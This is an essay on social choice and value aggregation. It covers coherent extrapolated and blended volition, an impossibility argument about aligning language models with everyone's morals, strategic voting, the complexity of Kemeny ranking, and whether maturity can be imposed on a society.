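These limits make the proposal much less alarming, but the last reply doesn't meet the objection. It gives the decisive veto to the *extrapolated* Fred, but the actual Fred would have to live under the machine. Yudkowsky argues that the living shouldn't have a veto, because people in 1800 would have been horrified by much of the year 2000, including interracial marriage, and they would have been wrong about that. But if people's horror is never enough to stop the machine, they also can't stop it when its prediction is mistaken. The case for acting without their consent is therefore strongest when the machine prevents a disaster almost nobody would choose, and weakest when it pursues a future only their predicted selves want.

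### Goertzel's alternatives

Goertzel's own proposal, *coherent aggregated volition*, starts from what people value and believe now. The machine looks for a set of goals and beliefs that does well on four criteria:

- It is logically consistent.
- It is compact, meaning that it has a short description.
- It is similar, on average, to the sets that people actually hold.
- Evidence supports its beliefs.

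The machine would keep updating the result as people changed, instead of predicting how they would mature. Goertzel accepts that the result would probably contain more of humanity's faults than an extrapolation would.

He also reports experiments with a reasoning program suggesting that gradual improvement may not be the best way to make beliefs consistent. When he repaired an inconsistent set one belief at a time, the result was sometimes very far from the original, even though there was a consistent set close to it. A program is only an analogy for a person, but the result gives a reason to search directly for a consistent set close to what people already believe.

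We can apply the idea to rankings by counting the pairs of values that two rankings order differently. LSE differs from SEL and ELS on two pairs each, so its total distance from the council's original profile is four. SEL and ELS also score four, and every other strict ranking scores five. These three rankings therefore tie on similarity, and we would need the other criteria, or a coin toss, to decide whether liberty, security or equality comes first.

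The result can also depend on how we average. Suppose Lena and Sam both hold LSE while Ella holds ESL, the exact reverse.

| Group ranking | Differences from Lena, Sam and Ella | Total | Total of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSE | 0, 0, 3 | 3 | 9 |
| SLE | 1, 1, 2 | 4 | 6 |
| LES | 1, 1, 2 | 4 | 6 |

If we add up the differences, the group should follow Lena and Sam, but if we square them first, large differences count for more and the group should compromise with Ella. Goertzel lists the method of averaging among several free parameters, along with how to weight the criteria and how to measure evidence. He considers this freedom an advantage and suspects that Yudkowsky's scheme would have it too if anyone made it equally precise. He is probably right, in which case both proposals require a choice between aggregation rules.

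In 2012 Goertzel renamed the idea *coherent blended volition*, because readers had confused aggregation with simple averaging. According to LessWrong's *Coherent Blended Volition*, he wanted a "conceptual blend" that brings different values together harmoniously, an idea he borrowed from research on creativity. A good blend might give Lena, Sam and Ella an option that none of them had thought of. But they could still disagree about which blend is most harmonious, so they would need a way to choose.

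### Is aligning AI with everyone impossible in principle?

Researchers have recently studied a similar question about language models. Developers commonly train these models on people's choices between pairs of answers, by fitting a score to each answer and rewarding the model for answers with high scores. A single set of scores can't represent a cycle, so this method is also relevant to the 2025 proof that cycles become almost certain when many options are ranked at random.

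Habib, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Mission Impossible*, go further. They argue that aligning a language model with everyone's moral views is impossible in principle and not merely difficult in practice. In their model, each group of people judges every action in every situation as either acceptable or unacceptable. A system achieves *universal moral alignment* if it only ever takes actions that all groups accept. In symbols, if π(a | c) is the probability that the system takes action a in situation c, and M_g(c, a) is 1 when group g accepts that action and 0 when it doesn't, then

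π(a | c) > 0 implies M_g(c, a) = 1 for every group g.

The argument assumes that each group has consistent moral views, that at least two groups disagree about some action in some situation, and that the system can't succeed just by refusing to act or giving empty answers.

Habib and colleagues' formal version of the second assumption is too weak to support their conclusion. Suppose one group accepts serving pork at a school lunch and another doesn't, but both accept vegetable soup. The groups disagree, yet the school can satisfy both by serving soup. The conclusion follows only if, in some situation, there is no action that every group accepts. The paper does describe the groups' views as "irreconcilably disjoint" when it states the result, but once we assume that, the impossibility follows almost immediately from the definition. The proof can't establish how often such situations occur,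 which is the important question.

The third assumption, as worded, forbids the system to rely on refusals, which excludes the central idea of Yudkowsky's proposal, that a machine should hold back where people disagree. The formal version requires only that at least one group accept each thing the system does, so it allows any refusal that some group accepts. If every group accepted refusals in disputed cases, a system could meet the formal definition of universal alignment by refusing in exactly those cases. It couldn't if some group thought the refusal itself was wrong, as people might if the system refused to help in an emergency.

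The definition also leaves little room for giving different groups different answers. Each group must also accept what the system does for the others, so it isn't enough for Sam to accept his answer and Ella to accept hers. Because the groups' judgements are fixed, the argument doesn't address whether people would come to agree if they learned more.

Another result in the paper is that a system can be unacceptable to every group because it gives them all equal shares. Suppose there are N groups, each of which accepts only its own favourite action, and the system chooses each action with probability 1/N. Every group will then find some of what the system does unacceptable. Habib and colleagues describe this as the policy that maximises welfare, but if welfare is the average share of groups that accept the action, always choosing the first group's favourite does just as well, and it satisfies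 that group completely.

A less strict version lets groups approve of actions to different degrees. Each group gives its favourite action a score of 1 and all others a low score ε, and is satisfied if the average score it gives the system's actions is at least τ. When the system divides its choices equally among N groups' favourites, each group's average is ε + (1 − ε)/N. If ε is 0.1 and τ is 0.4, three groups each get an average of exactly 0.4 and are all satisfied. If a fourth group joins, the average falls to 0.325 and no group is satisfied. The calculation assumes that no compromise scores well with everyone, since a single action that every group scored at 0.5 would satisfy any number of groups.

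Habib and colleagues conclude that developers should stop looking for one set of correct human values and build fair procedures for handling disagreement. They recommend asking people which actions they would accept or veto, as well as which of two answers they prefer. They also recommend testing how systems treat minorities when no answer is acceptable to everyone. These proposals are sensible even if universal alignment is possible in more cases than the paper's title suggests. Asking what people would accept could reveal compromises, such as the soup, that don't show up in pairwise choices.

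## If a coherent group ranking exists, what keeps a group from reaching it?

Asking people what they would accept reveals a compromise only if they answer honestly and someone can work out which compromise their answers support. Either condition can fail even in a group whose values are coherent. The council is such a group after Ella's switch. Lena holds LSE, Sam SEL and Ella ESL, so pairwise majority voting ranks security first, equality second and liberty third.

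### A lie that pays

Suppose the council uses the Borda count and breaks ties alphabetically.

| Ballots | Liberty | Security | Equality | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 5 | 7 | 6 | security |
| Ella reports ELS | 6 | 6 | 6 | equality, on the tie-break |
| Ella reports ELS and Lena reports SLE | 5 | 7 | 6 | security |

Ella wants equality to win, and she makes it win by falsely ranking security last. The ballots are now LSE, SEL and ELS, which form Condorcet's cycle. Someone who sees only the ballots can't tell whether the council's values are incoherent or a member is lying.

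Lena likes equality least, so she has a reason to lie too. If she expects Ella to lie, she can put security above liberty on her ballot, and security wins again.

A voter can change the winner by misreporting a ranking even when no tie-break is involved. In a 15-voter example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, option z beats option x by 52 points to 51. One voter's true ranking is y, x, z, w. By reporting x, y, w, z instead, this voter makes x win by 52 to 51.

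Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, confirmed a conjecture that no significant voting system can rule out such lies, at least if chance plays no part in the result. The economist Mark Satterthwaite published the same theorem in 1975. The *Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem* is that no rule for choosing a winner has all five of these properties:

- It works for every possible profile.
- It always picks exactly one winner.
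- At least three options can win, each under some profile.
- Nobody is a dictator, whose favourite among those options always wins.
- It is *strategy-proof*, meaning that nobody can ever get a result they prefer by misreporting their ranking.

The proof connects to Arrow's theorem. Suppose security wins under a strategy-proof rule, and Sam then changes his ballot without moving any option from below security to above it. Security must still win. To see why, suppose equality won instead. If Sam's new ballot ranks equality below security, someone who sincerely held that ranking would do better by submitting the old ballot. If the new ballot ranks equality above security, so did the old one, and someone who sincerely held the old ranking would do better by submitting the new ballot. In both cases someone would gain by misreporting their ranking, which a strategy-proof rule does not allow.

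We can turn the rule into a group ranking, assuming that ballots contain no ties and that every option can win. To compare two options, we move both to the top of every ballot, keeping each member's order between them, and rank the winner higher. The resulting ranking is transitive, respects unanimity and compares any two options using only the members' views of those two. Arrow's theorem therefore implies that the ranking has a dictator, whose favourite also always wins under the original rule.

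Some misreporting is benign. In the 2000 US presidential election, some people who liked Ralph Nader best voted for Al Gore, because they preferred Gore to George W. Bush and Nader had little chance of winning. Keith Dowding and Martin van Hees call this "sincere" manipulation and see nothing wrong with it. Ella's lie is harder to defend, because she claims to prefer liberty to security when liberty is actually her last choice.

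Conitzer and Walsh list other harms of tactical voting in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*. A popular option can lose because everybody expects it to lose. Well-informed voters gain influence over the rest, and people waste effort on tactics. Afterwards nobody knows how popular the losing options really were, which is the worst of these harms for a group trying to discover its own ranking.

The theorem doesn't show how often people will find a lie that helps them. To find hers, Ella had to know the other two ballots and the tie-break. *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election* (Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick, 1989) describes a voting rule under which finding the winner is easy but finding a useful lie is *NP-complete*, meaning it is as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. Under many standard rules, though, finding a useful lie is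 easy. Under the Borda count, a voter who knows the other ballots can look for one by putting the option they want to win at the top, then filling each lower place with any option that can go there without overtaking it. With three options, Ella can try all six possible ballots.

### Rules that make honesty safe

Moulin showed that if everyone's preferences are single-peaked along a known line and the group chooses the median favourite, no one can gain by misreporting their own. With security in the middle of the line, Ella could change the result only by naming liberty, which she likes least.

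However, this works only if her preferences really fit the line. If Ella held ELS, she would prefer liberty to security and would gain by naming liberty. The council could refuse ballots that don't fit the line, but Conitzer and Walsh observe that this forces some voters to misreport their preferences.

Voting rules that use chance can also remove the incentive to vote strategically, but only a limited set of them do. Gibbard proved in 1977 that any strategy-proof rule that uses chance is a lottery over simple rules in which either only one person's ballot can affect the result or only two options can win.

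The council could draw a member's name and adopt that member's favourite. Nobody would have a reason to lie, but liberty, which the council ranks last, would win a third of the time. Or it could draw two of the three priorities and vote between them. Security would win in two of the three possible draws, and equality in the other. But security would lose whenever the draw left it out, even if all three members put it first.

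### Too many rankings to compare

Even with honest ballots, finding the group's ranking can take a lot of work. In 1959 the mathematician John Kemeny proposed choosing the ranking that has the fewest disagreements with the members' rankings, counting one for each pair of options that a member orders differently. For Lena, Sam and Ella this is SEL, which has two disagreements with Lena, one with Ella and none with Sam, for a total of three. Every other ranking has at least four.

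*Kemeny's rule* is a systematic version of Condorcet's remedy for cycles. Peters (2026) explains in *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters* that the rule amounts to overruling majorities until no cycle remains, while keeping the sum of the overruled majorities' margins as small as possible. In Condorcet's example with 60 voters, the rule overrules A's six-vote win over B, as he proposed. With many options, however, the cycles overlap, and overruling one majority changes which others are worth overruling.

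Three options can be ranked in only six ways, but ten can be ranked in 3,628,800. Twenty have about 2.4 quintillion rankings, so a computer that checked a billion a second would need 77 years. A faster method builds the best ranking of each set of options from the best rankings of its smaller subsets. This is manageable for twenty options, which have only about a million subsets, but not for a hundred, which have about 10³⁰.

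Nobody knows a method that is always fast. *Voting schemes for which it can be difficult to tell who won* (1989), by Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick, studied a different rule, proposed by Charles Dodgson (Lewis Carroll). It proved that telling whether a particular candidate has won under Dodgson's rule is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems. In Georgia Tech's *Voting and social choice*, Bartholdi points out that a candidate's term might expire before anyone could establish that he had won.

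Later researchers credit the same three authors with the first hardness result for Kemeny's rule. In 2001 Cynthia Dwork and colleagues showed that finding a Kemeny ranking is hard even with four voters. With two voters it is easy, because each voter's own ranking is a Kemeny ranking. The case of three voters stayed open for 25 years, until Peters showed that it is hard too, using a proof that an AI model found and that was then simplified. Madarasi (2026) independently proved the same result in *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings*. So finding a Kemeny ranking can be hard even for a council of three, if it has enough options to rank.

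Madarasi also proves that, with only three voters, it is hard even to check whether a proposed ranking is the best one. If a consultant gave the council a ranking of 200 projects and called it optimal, a better ranking would disprove the claim, but there might be no quick way to confirm it.

The difficulty disappears if more than two-thirds of the members agree on each pair of options. Suppose majorities of that size preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. Fewer than a third of the members would oppose each majority, so at least one person would belong to all three. That person's own preferences would form a cycle, which is impossible. The majority ranking is therefore coherent, it is the Kemeny ranking, and a computer can find it quickly. Madarasi shows that the problem can already be hard when support is exactly two-thirds on every pair.

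Hardness results concern the worst cases, and many real cases are much easier. Betzler, Bredereck and Niedermeier, in *Partial Kernelization for Rank Aggregation*, found exact Kemeny rankings for some real collections of more than 100 options within milliseconds. Their data included lists of web pages from four search engines and results from sports competitions. One of their methods looks for a set of options that each beat or tie with every option outside it. Those options can go at the top of the ranking, and the two groups can be ranked separately. When they couldn't solve a case completely, they could often settle the top and bottom of the ranking.

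*Efficient space reduction techniques by optimized majority rules for the Kemeny aggregation* (Phung and Hamel, 2025) reports that a related approach can handle up to a thousand options. *Experiments with Kemeny ranking* (Ali and Meilă, 2012) compares 104 algorithms and combinations of algorithms, finds that practical problems have strong, weak or no consensus, and recommends different methods for each type. But search engines answering the same query have a good deal in common, so a group with deeply divided values can't assume that its problem will be as easy as ranking web pages.

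A group could avoid this difficulty by using the Borda count, which needs only addition. But the Borda count can fail to pick an option that beats every other in pairwise votes. In the example with 15 voters, z is still such an option after the lie, but the Borda count gave the win to x. Kemeny's rule always puts such an option first, so it would have kept z on top.

### Too much to ask

Even with honest voters and enough computing power, a group can't reach a coherent ranking if its members can't say what they prefer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in welfare economics the options are whole states of a society. Few people have compared more than a handful of those.

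Suppose the town faces 30 separate yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to build a clinic and whether to close a road. There are 2³⁰ possible packages of decisions, more than a billion. If we try to learn Lena's ranking of the packages by asking her yes-or-no questions, each answer can at best halve the number of rankings she might hold. For ten options, she may need to answer at least 22 questions, because 21 answers can distinguish only 2,097,152 of the 3,628,800 possible rankings. For a billion packages, she would need to answer about 31 billion. At one answer a second, without stopping, that would take her more than 900 years.

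Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2005 that, under the Borda count, the council saves little time in the worst case by asking only enough to find the winner. The information that members must provide still grows at the same rate as the information in their complete rankings.

In 2006, Noam Nisan and Ilya Segal proved a related result about dividing items between two people who may value every bundle differently. Any procedure that always finds the most valuable division must also find a price for every possible bundle, which for 30 items again means more than a billion prices.

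In practice, groups save effort by assuming that preferences have some structure. If Lena's opinion on each question doesn't depend on the answers to the others, 30 replies are enough to identify her favourite package. But this assumption fails when money is short. Someone may want a night shelter only if the town isn't already paying for a clinic. The council can also draw up a shortlist, but this gives power to whoever chooses the options.

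Yudkowsky's proposed machine would predict people's answers, so Lena wouldn't have to spend 900 years answering questions. If it could read her values without relying on what she told it, she couldn't mislead it. But Lena may have no ranking of most of the billion packages for it to predict. The machine would then have to decide how she would form one, which brings back the problem of the many possible Lenas.

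### What people can't do and what they won't

In *Political Feasibility* (2012), Pablo Gilabert and Holly Lawford-Smith offer a way to sort these obstacles. They ask whether particular people in a particular situation can bring about a particular result. *Hard constraints*, such as the laws of logic and nature, rule a result out. *Soft constraints*, such as poverty, bad institutions or hostile customs, only make success less likely, and people can often loosen them over time.

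Feasibility therefore has two senses. In the first, a result is feasible if no hard constraint rules it out. The second comes in degrees, and one result is more feasible than another if an attempt to bring it about would be more likely to succeed.

The words "given that they tried" matter because people often don't try. The philosopher David Estlund, who defends demanding ideals of justice in *Utopophobia* (2020), holds that a person is able to do something if trying, and not giving up, would tend to succeed. A man may be so selfish that he will never stop dumping his rubbish by the roadside, but it doesn't follow that he can't stop, and his selfishness is no excuse.

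| What the council might want to do | What stands in the way | Can't or won't? |
|---|---|---|
| Find a rule with all five properties in the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem | Logic (hard) | Can't |
| Get honest ballots from Lena and Ella | Temptation and distrust (soft) | Can, but may not |
| Compute the Kemeny ranking of ten options | Very little, with a computer | Can |
| Compute it for a thousand options with no clear consensus | Known methods and computing power (soft, as far as anyone has proved) | Perhaps can't yet |
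| Ask each member for a full ranking of a billion packages | The length of a human life (hard) | Can't |
| Ask each member to compare a few plans | Time and attention (soft) | Can, but may not |

The first two rows are easy to confuse. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem proves that no acceptable rule can *guarantee* that voters do best by being honest. People can still be honest, and if Lena, Sam and Ella all filled in their ballots truthfully, the ordinary Borda count would return the council's majority ranking. The council would still have to trust them to do so, whichever acceptable rule it used.

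The entry on computing is the least certain. Hardness results depend on the widely held but unproven belief that no fast general method exists for NP-complete problems. They also concern only the worst cases, so they don't establish that any particular set of a thousand options is too hard to rank.

Estlund's distinction is right about blame. Ella shouldn't be able to excuse her lie by saying she is the sort of person who lies. But predicting the lie is still just as useful. If Lena knows that Ella will lie, Lena has to plan for it, whether or not Ella could tell the truth.

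### Is it better to get closer?

Lena's honesty can lead to a result that she and Sam like less, even though one more honest ballot might seem to bring the council closer to the ideal. Suppose she and Ella have both been lying, as in the last row of the Borda table, and security has been winning. If Lena alone switches to her true ranking, there are two honest ballots instead of one, and equality wins, which she and Sam both like less than security.

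This is an instance of a problem that the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster described in *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956). They showed that if something prevents an economy from meeting one of the conditions for efficiency, meeting the remaining conditions is, in general, no longer the best policy. They also showed that an economy that meets more of the conditions isn't necessarily better than one that meets fewer.

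A polluting monopoly is a common example. A monopoly usually produces too little, to keep its prices high, while a firm that doesn't pay for its pollution produces too much. If a town breaks up the monopoly but can't control the pollution, output rises and the air gets dirtier. The town may end up worse off even though it has fixed one of the two problems.

Lipsey and Lancaster's result doesn't mean that partial improvements usually do harm. If Ella had become honest and Lena had gone on lying, security would still have won, with eight points to equality's six and liberty's four. The theorem is a reason to judge each step by its effects, given what everyone else will do, rather than by how many features of the ideal are in place.

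Amartya Sen argues in *The Idea of Justice* (2009) that we don't need an ideal to compare the options we have. We can tell which of two mountains is taller without knowing that Everest is the tallest. Knowing the best option also doesn't tell us how to rank the rest. Someone who prefers red wine to white may prefer either to a mixture of the two, even though the mixture is closer to red wine than white wine is.

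This suits a group that can't rank a billion packages. Sam and Ella can see that raising both budgets by $30,000 is better for them than raising neither, without knowing which budgets would be best. But a group that relies only on comparisons can also end up worse off, as all three members did after the series of majority votes that cut policing by $96,000.

The philosopher A. John Simmons argued in 2010 that a group may have to make things worse for a while to reach the best outcome. Suppose a town could build a bridge and a road to it, but neither is useful without the other. A council that only compared single purchases with the town as it is would never build either. To consider building both, it has to think about a larger goal, though that goal needn't be a perfect town.

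Estlund accepts the warning about partial improvements, and calls it a fallacy to assume that having more parts of a good whole must be better than having fewer. In one of his examples, a patient will die unless one doctor operates and another stitches the wound, but both doctors intend to go golfing instead. If the first operates and the second still plays golf, the patient will die in agony, so the first doctor shouldn't operate alone. The two of them still ought to save the patient, even if they never will. Estlund thinks a standard of justice can be correct in the same way, and worth understanding even if it gives us no useful instructions.

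Sen has the stronger argument about what the council should do next. We can tell that Lena's sudden honesty would make the result worse just from knowing that most members prefer security to equality, without using the ideal of an honest council. Estlund's standard instead lets us judge whether Ella does anything wrong when she lies, and the judgment would be the same even if she were certain never to stop.

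## Can maturity be imposed on a society?

Lena and Sam might decide that the best way to deal with Ella's lies is to change her. Suppose they are convinced that ten years of study would lead all three members to prefer SEL, but Ella refuses to study. They could force her to attend classes, or they could give up on her and design the town's schools so that every child grows up preferring SEL.

Someone who objects to these plans could mean any of three things:

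- Nobody can make other people mature.
- The attempt would produce something else, such as obedience, and destroy the maturity it was supposed to create.
- It would be wrong to try, even if it worked.

A single success would refute the claim that it can't be done, but it wouldn't show that anyone had a right to do it.

Compulsion also works better on some parts of maturity than on others. The town can make Ella sit through a course on police patrols and pass a test, so it can probably make her better informed. It can make her write an essay on each side of the question, though she may do this without reflecting much. It is hardest to see how the town could make her judge for herself.

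### Kant's guardians

In *What is Enlightenment?* (1784), the German philosopher Immanuel Kant equates maturity with judging for oneself. He defines immaturity as the inability to use one's own understanding without direction from someone else, and he considers it people's own fault if they lack courage rather than reason.

By this standard, a well-informed person can be immature. Kant describes people who rely on a book for their understanding, a pastor for their conscience and a doctor for their diet. If Lena and Sam drilled Ella until she could recite the case for SEL, she would still be relying on someone else's understanding.

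Kant thought a revolution could bring down a despot but could never truly reform the way people think. People who are used to taking directions will take them from the new rulers, and new prejudices will control them just as the old ones did. He added that prejudices can end up harming those who spread them. If Lena and Sam taught the town to revere SEL and later changed their minds, the town might not let them say so.

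This is an argument against replacing one set of guardians with another, but Kant did not oppose all compulsion. He thought an officer must obey orders and a citizen must pay taxes, but both should be free to publish their criticisms. A clergyman must teach his church's creed to his congregation, but as a scholar he may tell the reading public what he thinks is wrong with it. On this view, the council may make Ella comply with the budget as long as she can keep arguing against it.

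Kant expected that a public with this freedom would almost certainly enlighten itself, though slowly. An experiment published in 2019 by the economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang suggests that freedom may not be enough by itself. They gave university students in Beijing access to the uncensored internet and followed them for 18 months. Access alone did not lead the students to seek out politically sensitive news. When the researchers temporarily encouraged some of them to read it, those students kept reading after the encouragement stopped, and their knowledge and political attitudes changed substantially.

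The experiment suggests that having a freedom may not be enough to make people use it, and that getting them to use it may take much less than force. It doesn't refute Kant, since 18 months is a short time and reading in private isn't the same as being free to argue in public.

### What nobody can produce on command

The social theorist Jon Elster, in *States that are essentially by-products*, describes mental and social states that can come about only as by-products of actions taken for other purposes. Spontaneity is an example. People who try to be spontaneous fail because they keep checking whether they are succeeding. Ordering someone else to be spontaneous also fails, because obeying an order isn't spontaneous.

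"Think for yourself" can get someone to start thinking without determining what they conclude, even though it looks like an order of the same kind. If Ella adopts a conclusion because Lena told her to, she isn't thinking for herself. But a pupil may begin a geometry problem only because the teacher insists, and then accept the answer because she can follow the proof.

There are also indirect methods. We can't fall asleep by trying hard to, but we can take a pill. *States that are essentially by-products*, Elster's later chapter of the same title, considers whether such methods defeat the argument. For maturity, they seem to defeat at least the strictest version. Parents who want an independent daughter can let her manage her own money and settle her own quarrels. They are aiming at her maturity and often achieve it, while she is thinking only about the money and the quarrels.

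Elster (1986), in *The market and the forum*, applies the idea to politics, arguing that taking part in politics educates people only if they have some other reason to take part. For example, if the town let a panel of residents decide how to spend $60,000, the members would have a reason to learn about patrols and housing, and might become better judges of both. But if the council announced that it had already decided, and that the panel existed only to improve its members, they would have little reason to prepare for the next meeting.

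So Elster's argument limits how a society can pursue maturity more than whether it can pursue it. A town that wants mature citizens would do better to let them make real decisions than to teach them about maturity.

### Rousseau's lawgiver

Jean-Jacques Rousseau wrote in *The Social Contract* (1762) that anyone who refuses to obey the general will must be "forced to be free". The *general will* is what citizens want as members of the community, which may differ from what each wants as a private person.

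Rousseau's phrase "forced to be free" is less sinister in context. He was discussing people who want the rights of a citizen without the duties. He argued that when the whole community makes everyone obey the same laws, it protects each citizen from depending on any particular person. If everyone has to pay for the police, for example, Sam needn't rely on a rich neighbour who pays for them and decides whom they protect. This argument defends enforcing the law and doesn't require changing what Sam values.

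*The Legislator*, a later chapter of the same book, is more relevant to Lena and Sam. Rousseau writes there that anyone who founds a people's institutions must feel able to change human nature. But he sees a circular problem, because good institutions would teach people to care about the common good, yet people must already care about it before they will accept those institutions.

Rousseau thought lawgivers had escaped the circle by claiming that their laws came from the gods. People then obeyed willingly without understanding the reasons for the laws. He also insisted that the lawgiver have no power to enact laws, and that the people vote freely on every proposal. But a free vote protects people much less if somebody has deceived them about what they are voting on. Claiming divine authority may create good institutions, but at first it makes citizens less mature, because they depend on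 a false authority.

Rousseau's circle is easier to escape than he suggests, because people can want their children to have what they never had themselves. Each generation therefore only has to be mature enough to take the next step. For example, parents who can't read may vote for a school, and their children can then see the need for a library.

### Berlin and the "real" self

Isaiah Berlin (1969), in *Two Concepts of Liberty*, traces how a reasonable idea can turn into an excuse for tyranny. He first gave the argument in a lecture in 1958. It runs roughly as follows:

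1. It is sometimes right to coerce people for the sake of a goal, such as public health, that they would pursue themselves if they were more enlightened.
2. I know what these people need better than they do, and they wouldn't resist if they were as rational and wise as I am.
3. They already want it, whatever they say, because each of them has a "real" self that wants it.
4. So I am not coercing them, and they are free even while they struggle against me.

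Berlin accepted the first step and allowed that the second might sometimes be true. In a 1962 interview, published with the drafts of *Two Concepts of Liberty*, he accepted that people may need some goods, such as security, whether or not they want them. But he called the third step a "monstrous impersonation" because it treats what people would choose if they were different as what they actually choose. Anyone who takes that step can dismiss every protest as coming from the wrong self.

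Even if a fully informed Ella would prefer SEL, she doesn't agree with Lena and Sam now, so they still have to justify overruling her. Overruling people also needs justification when a machine does it based on their predicted wishes.

Berlin thought the excuse tempted people who believe that all rational aims fit into one pattern and that conflict arises only because some people aren't rational enough. A ruler who believes this can treat resistance as proof that the resister needs more education. Because the case for convergence is weak, there is also reason to distrust such a ruler.

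The German philosopher Johann Gottlieb Fichte, whom Berlin quotes, defended compulsion as a kind of education and expected pupils to recognise the reasons for it later. Children often do. But later approval doesn't prove much, because successful indoctrination also produces it. Berlin observed that if freedom means only doing what one wishes, a tyrant could free his subjects by training them to wish for the life he had planned.

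Berlin argued, against John Stuart Mill, that integrity, love of truth and "fiery individualism" had grown at least as often in severely disciplined communities, such as those of the Calvinists in Scotland and New England, as in tolerant ones. He gave no figures, but if he was right, people can learn to judge for themselves even under heavy compulsion. That would count against the claim that compulsion always destroys what it is meant to produce. Lena and Sam could hardly rely on it, though, because the Calvinists wanted godliness, and any independence they produced seems to have been a by-product in Elster's sense.

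### Who decides when people are mature?

Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) argues against this sort of compulsion, allowing society to use force against an adult only to prevent harm to others. Others may reason or plead with people who are harming only themselves, but may not compel them.

Mill excluded children and what he called "backward states of society" from his rule of liberty. He considered despotism a legitimate way to govern "barbarians" if the ruler aimed to improve them and actually did so. The rule would apply once a people could improve through free and equal discussion.

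That exception suited British imperial rule in India, which Mill defended in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). He had worked from 1823 to 1858 for the East India Company, which ruled much of the country. Berlin lists colonial administrators among those who argued that the wise may compel the ignorant in order to educate them.

The two exceptions differ in how they end. Childhood ends on a date that the law sets for everyone, and parents who disagree with their daughter can't postpone it. Colonial subjects had no such date. Their rulers decided whether they were ready, and would have lost power by deciding that they were. The Indian National Congress began meeting in 1885 to debate how Britain governed the country, which looks very much like the discussion Mill was waiting for, but British rule continued until 1947. British rule also did not do well by Mill's own test of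 actual improvement. India's 1951 census found that only about 18% of the population could read and write.

A test of maturity depends on the judgment of whoever writes it, so it may be no fairer than a ruler's opinion. If the examiners pass only people who share their values, agreement among those who pass will prove nothing, as with Kohlberg's highest stage. If they test only factual knowledge, they won't learn whether people can judge for themselves. Examiners can also cheat, as officials in the American South did when they used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting. Congress suspended such tests there in 1965.

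Even honest examiners would make mistakes. Suppose a town has 900 mature adults and 100 immature ones, and a test gives the right result for 90% of each group.

| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| 900 mature adults | 810 | 90 |
| 100 immature adults | 10 | 90 |

Half of the 180 people who fail are mature, so if the town sends everyone who fails to compulsory classes, it will send 90 people wrongly.

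Governments test people's competence in other areas, such as driving. But we can check a driving test against accidents, and we have no similar way to check whether a test correctly identifies people with mature values. This seems a better objection to Lena and Sam's plan for Ella than the claim that nobody can make anyone mature. All the evidence Lena and Sam have of her immaturity depends on her disagreeing with them or refusing to take their course.

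### Pretending to agree

Once people know which values the authorities approve of, they have a reason to pretend to hold them. The economist Timur Kuran calls it *preference falsification* when people misrepresent what they want because of social pressure. Ella, who lied on her ballot to win a vote, might lie to keep her job if she lived in a town that punished dissent.

Kuran used the idea in 1991 to explain why the revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone. In his account, people speak out once enough others have, and how many is enough varies from person to person.

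Suppose ten residents all secretly oppose the official ranking, SEL. One will speak out regardless. Two more will speak once two people have. The other seven will speak once three, four, five, six, seven, eight and nine people have, respectively. Only one person speaks, so the ranking appears to have 90% support. Then one of the two residents who were waiting for two people becomes slightly braver and needs only one. She speaks, bringing the total to two. That prompts the other to speak, and so on until all ten have spoken. Apparent support has fallen from 90% to zero, although nobody's values have changed.

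Kuran reports a survey of East Germans taken a few months after the Berlin Wall fell. Only 5% said that a year earlier they had expected such a peaceful revolution, and 76% said it had completely surprised them. If the citizens hadn't known how much opposition there was, their rulers could hardly have known whether decades of political education had worked.

Preference falsification can also make a group look coherent when it isn't. If Lena and Ella both feel they have to say SEL in public, the council appears unanimous, but its members' real rankings may still form a cycle.

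The pretended agreement may eventually become real. Kuran argues that when people hide their opinions, they also stop sharing the facts and arguments behind them. Children who never hear anyone defend liberty may sincerely come to prefer security. The town would then genuinely agree, but only because one generation kept quiet and the next was badly informed.

### What governments have managed to change

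Governments can change people's values, at least on some questions. Germany was divided from 1945 to 1990, with a communist government in the East and a market economy in the West. *Good-bye Lenin (or not?)* (Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln, 2007) compared the attitudes of East and West Germans after reunification, when East Germans no longer had to please a communist government. It used surveys from 1997 and 2002 that asked whether the state or individuals should be responsible for financial security, for example in old age or unemployment.

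Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln found that East Germans favoured a larger role for the state than West Germans did, and that economic incentives didn't fully explain the difference. The difference was especially large among older people, who had lived under communism for longer. East Germans' views were moving towards those of West Germans, at a rate that would close the gap in one to two generations.

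That estimate may have been too optimistic. *Good Bye Lenin Revisited* reports that 27 years after reunification, East Germans still favored redistribution more strongly than West Germans, and that convergence had slowed considerably. Data on people born after reunification suggest that parents pass these preferences on to their children.

The division of Germany was an imperfect experiment. Sascha Becker, Lukas Mergele and Ludger Woessmann pointed out in 2020 that the two regions already differed in many ways before the Second World War. About a fifth of East Germany's population also fled west before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and the people who left weren't a random sample. Some of the later difference in attitudes may therefore not be due to communism. The pattern by age is harder to explain this way, though older people may differ for other reasons too.

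Even if communism did cause the difference, we can't tell how much of it came from indoctrination. *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, mentions both state intervention and indoctrination as possible causes. A woman who relied on state childcare for years and found it useful has learned from experience, and her support for it may be mature.

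The East German government also failed to get much of what it wanted. In the country's first free election, in March 1990, the ruling party's successor won only about 16% of the vote. Four decades of communist rule seem to have left many people wanting a generous state but not the party that had provided it.

China's school curriculum reform gives better evidence about deliberate teaching. In *Curriculum and Ideology* (2017), Davide Cantoni and colleagues studied new high-school textbooks that the government introduced in different provinces in different years between 2004 and 2010. They surveyed nearly 2,000 students at Peking University and compared those who had used the new books with those who had used the old ones, allowing for differences between provinces and between years.

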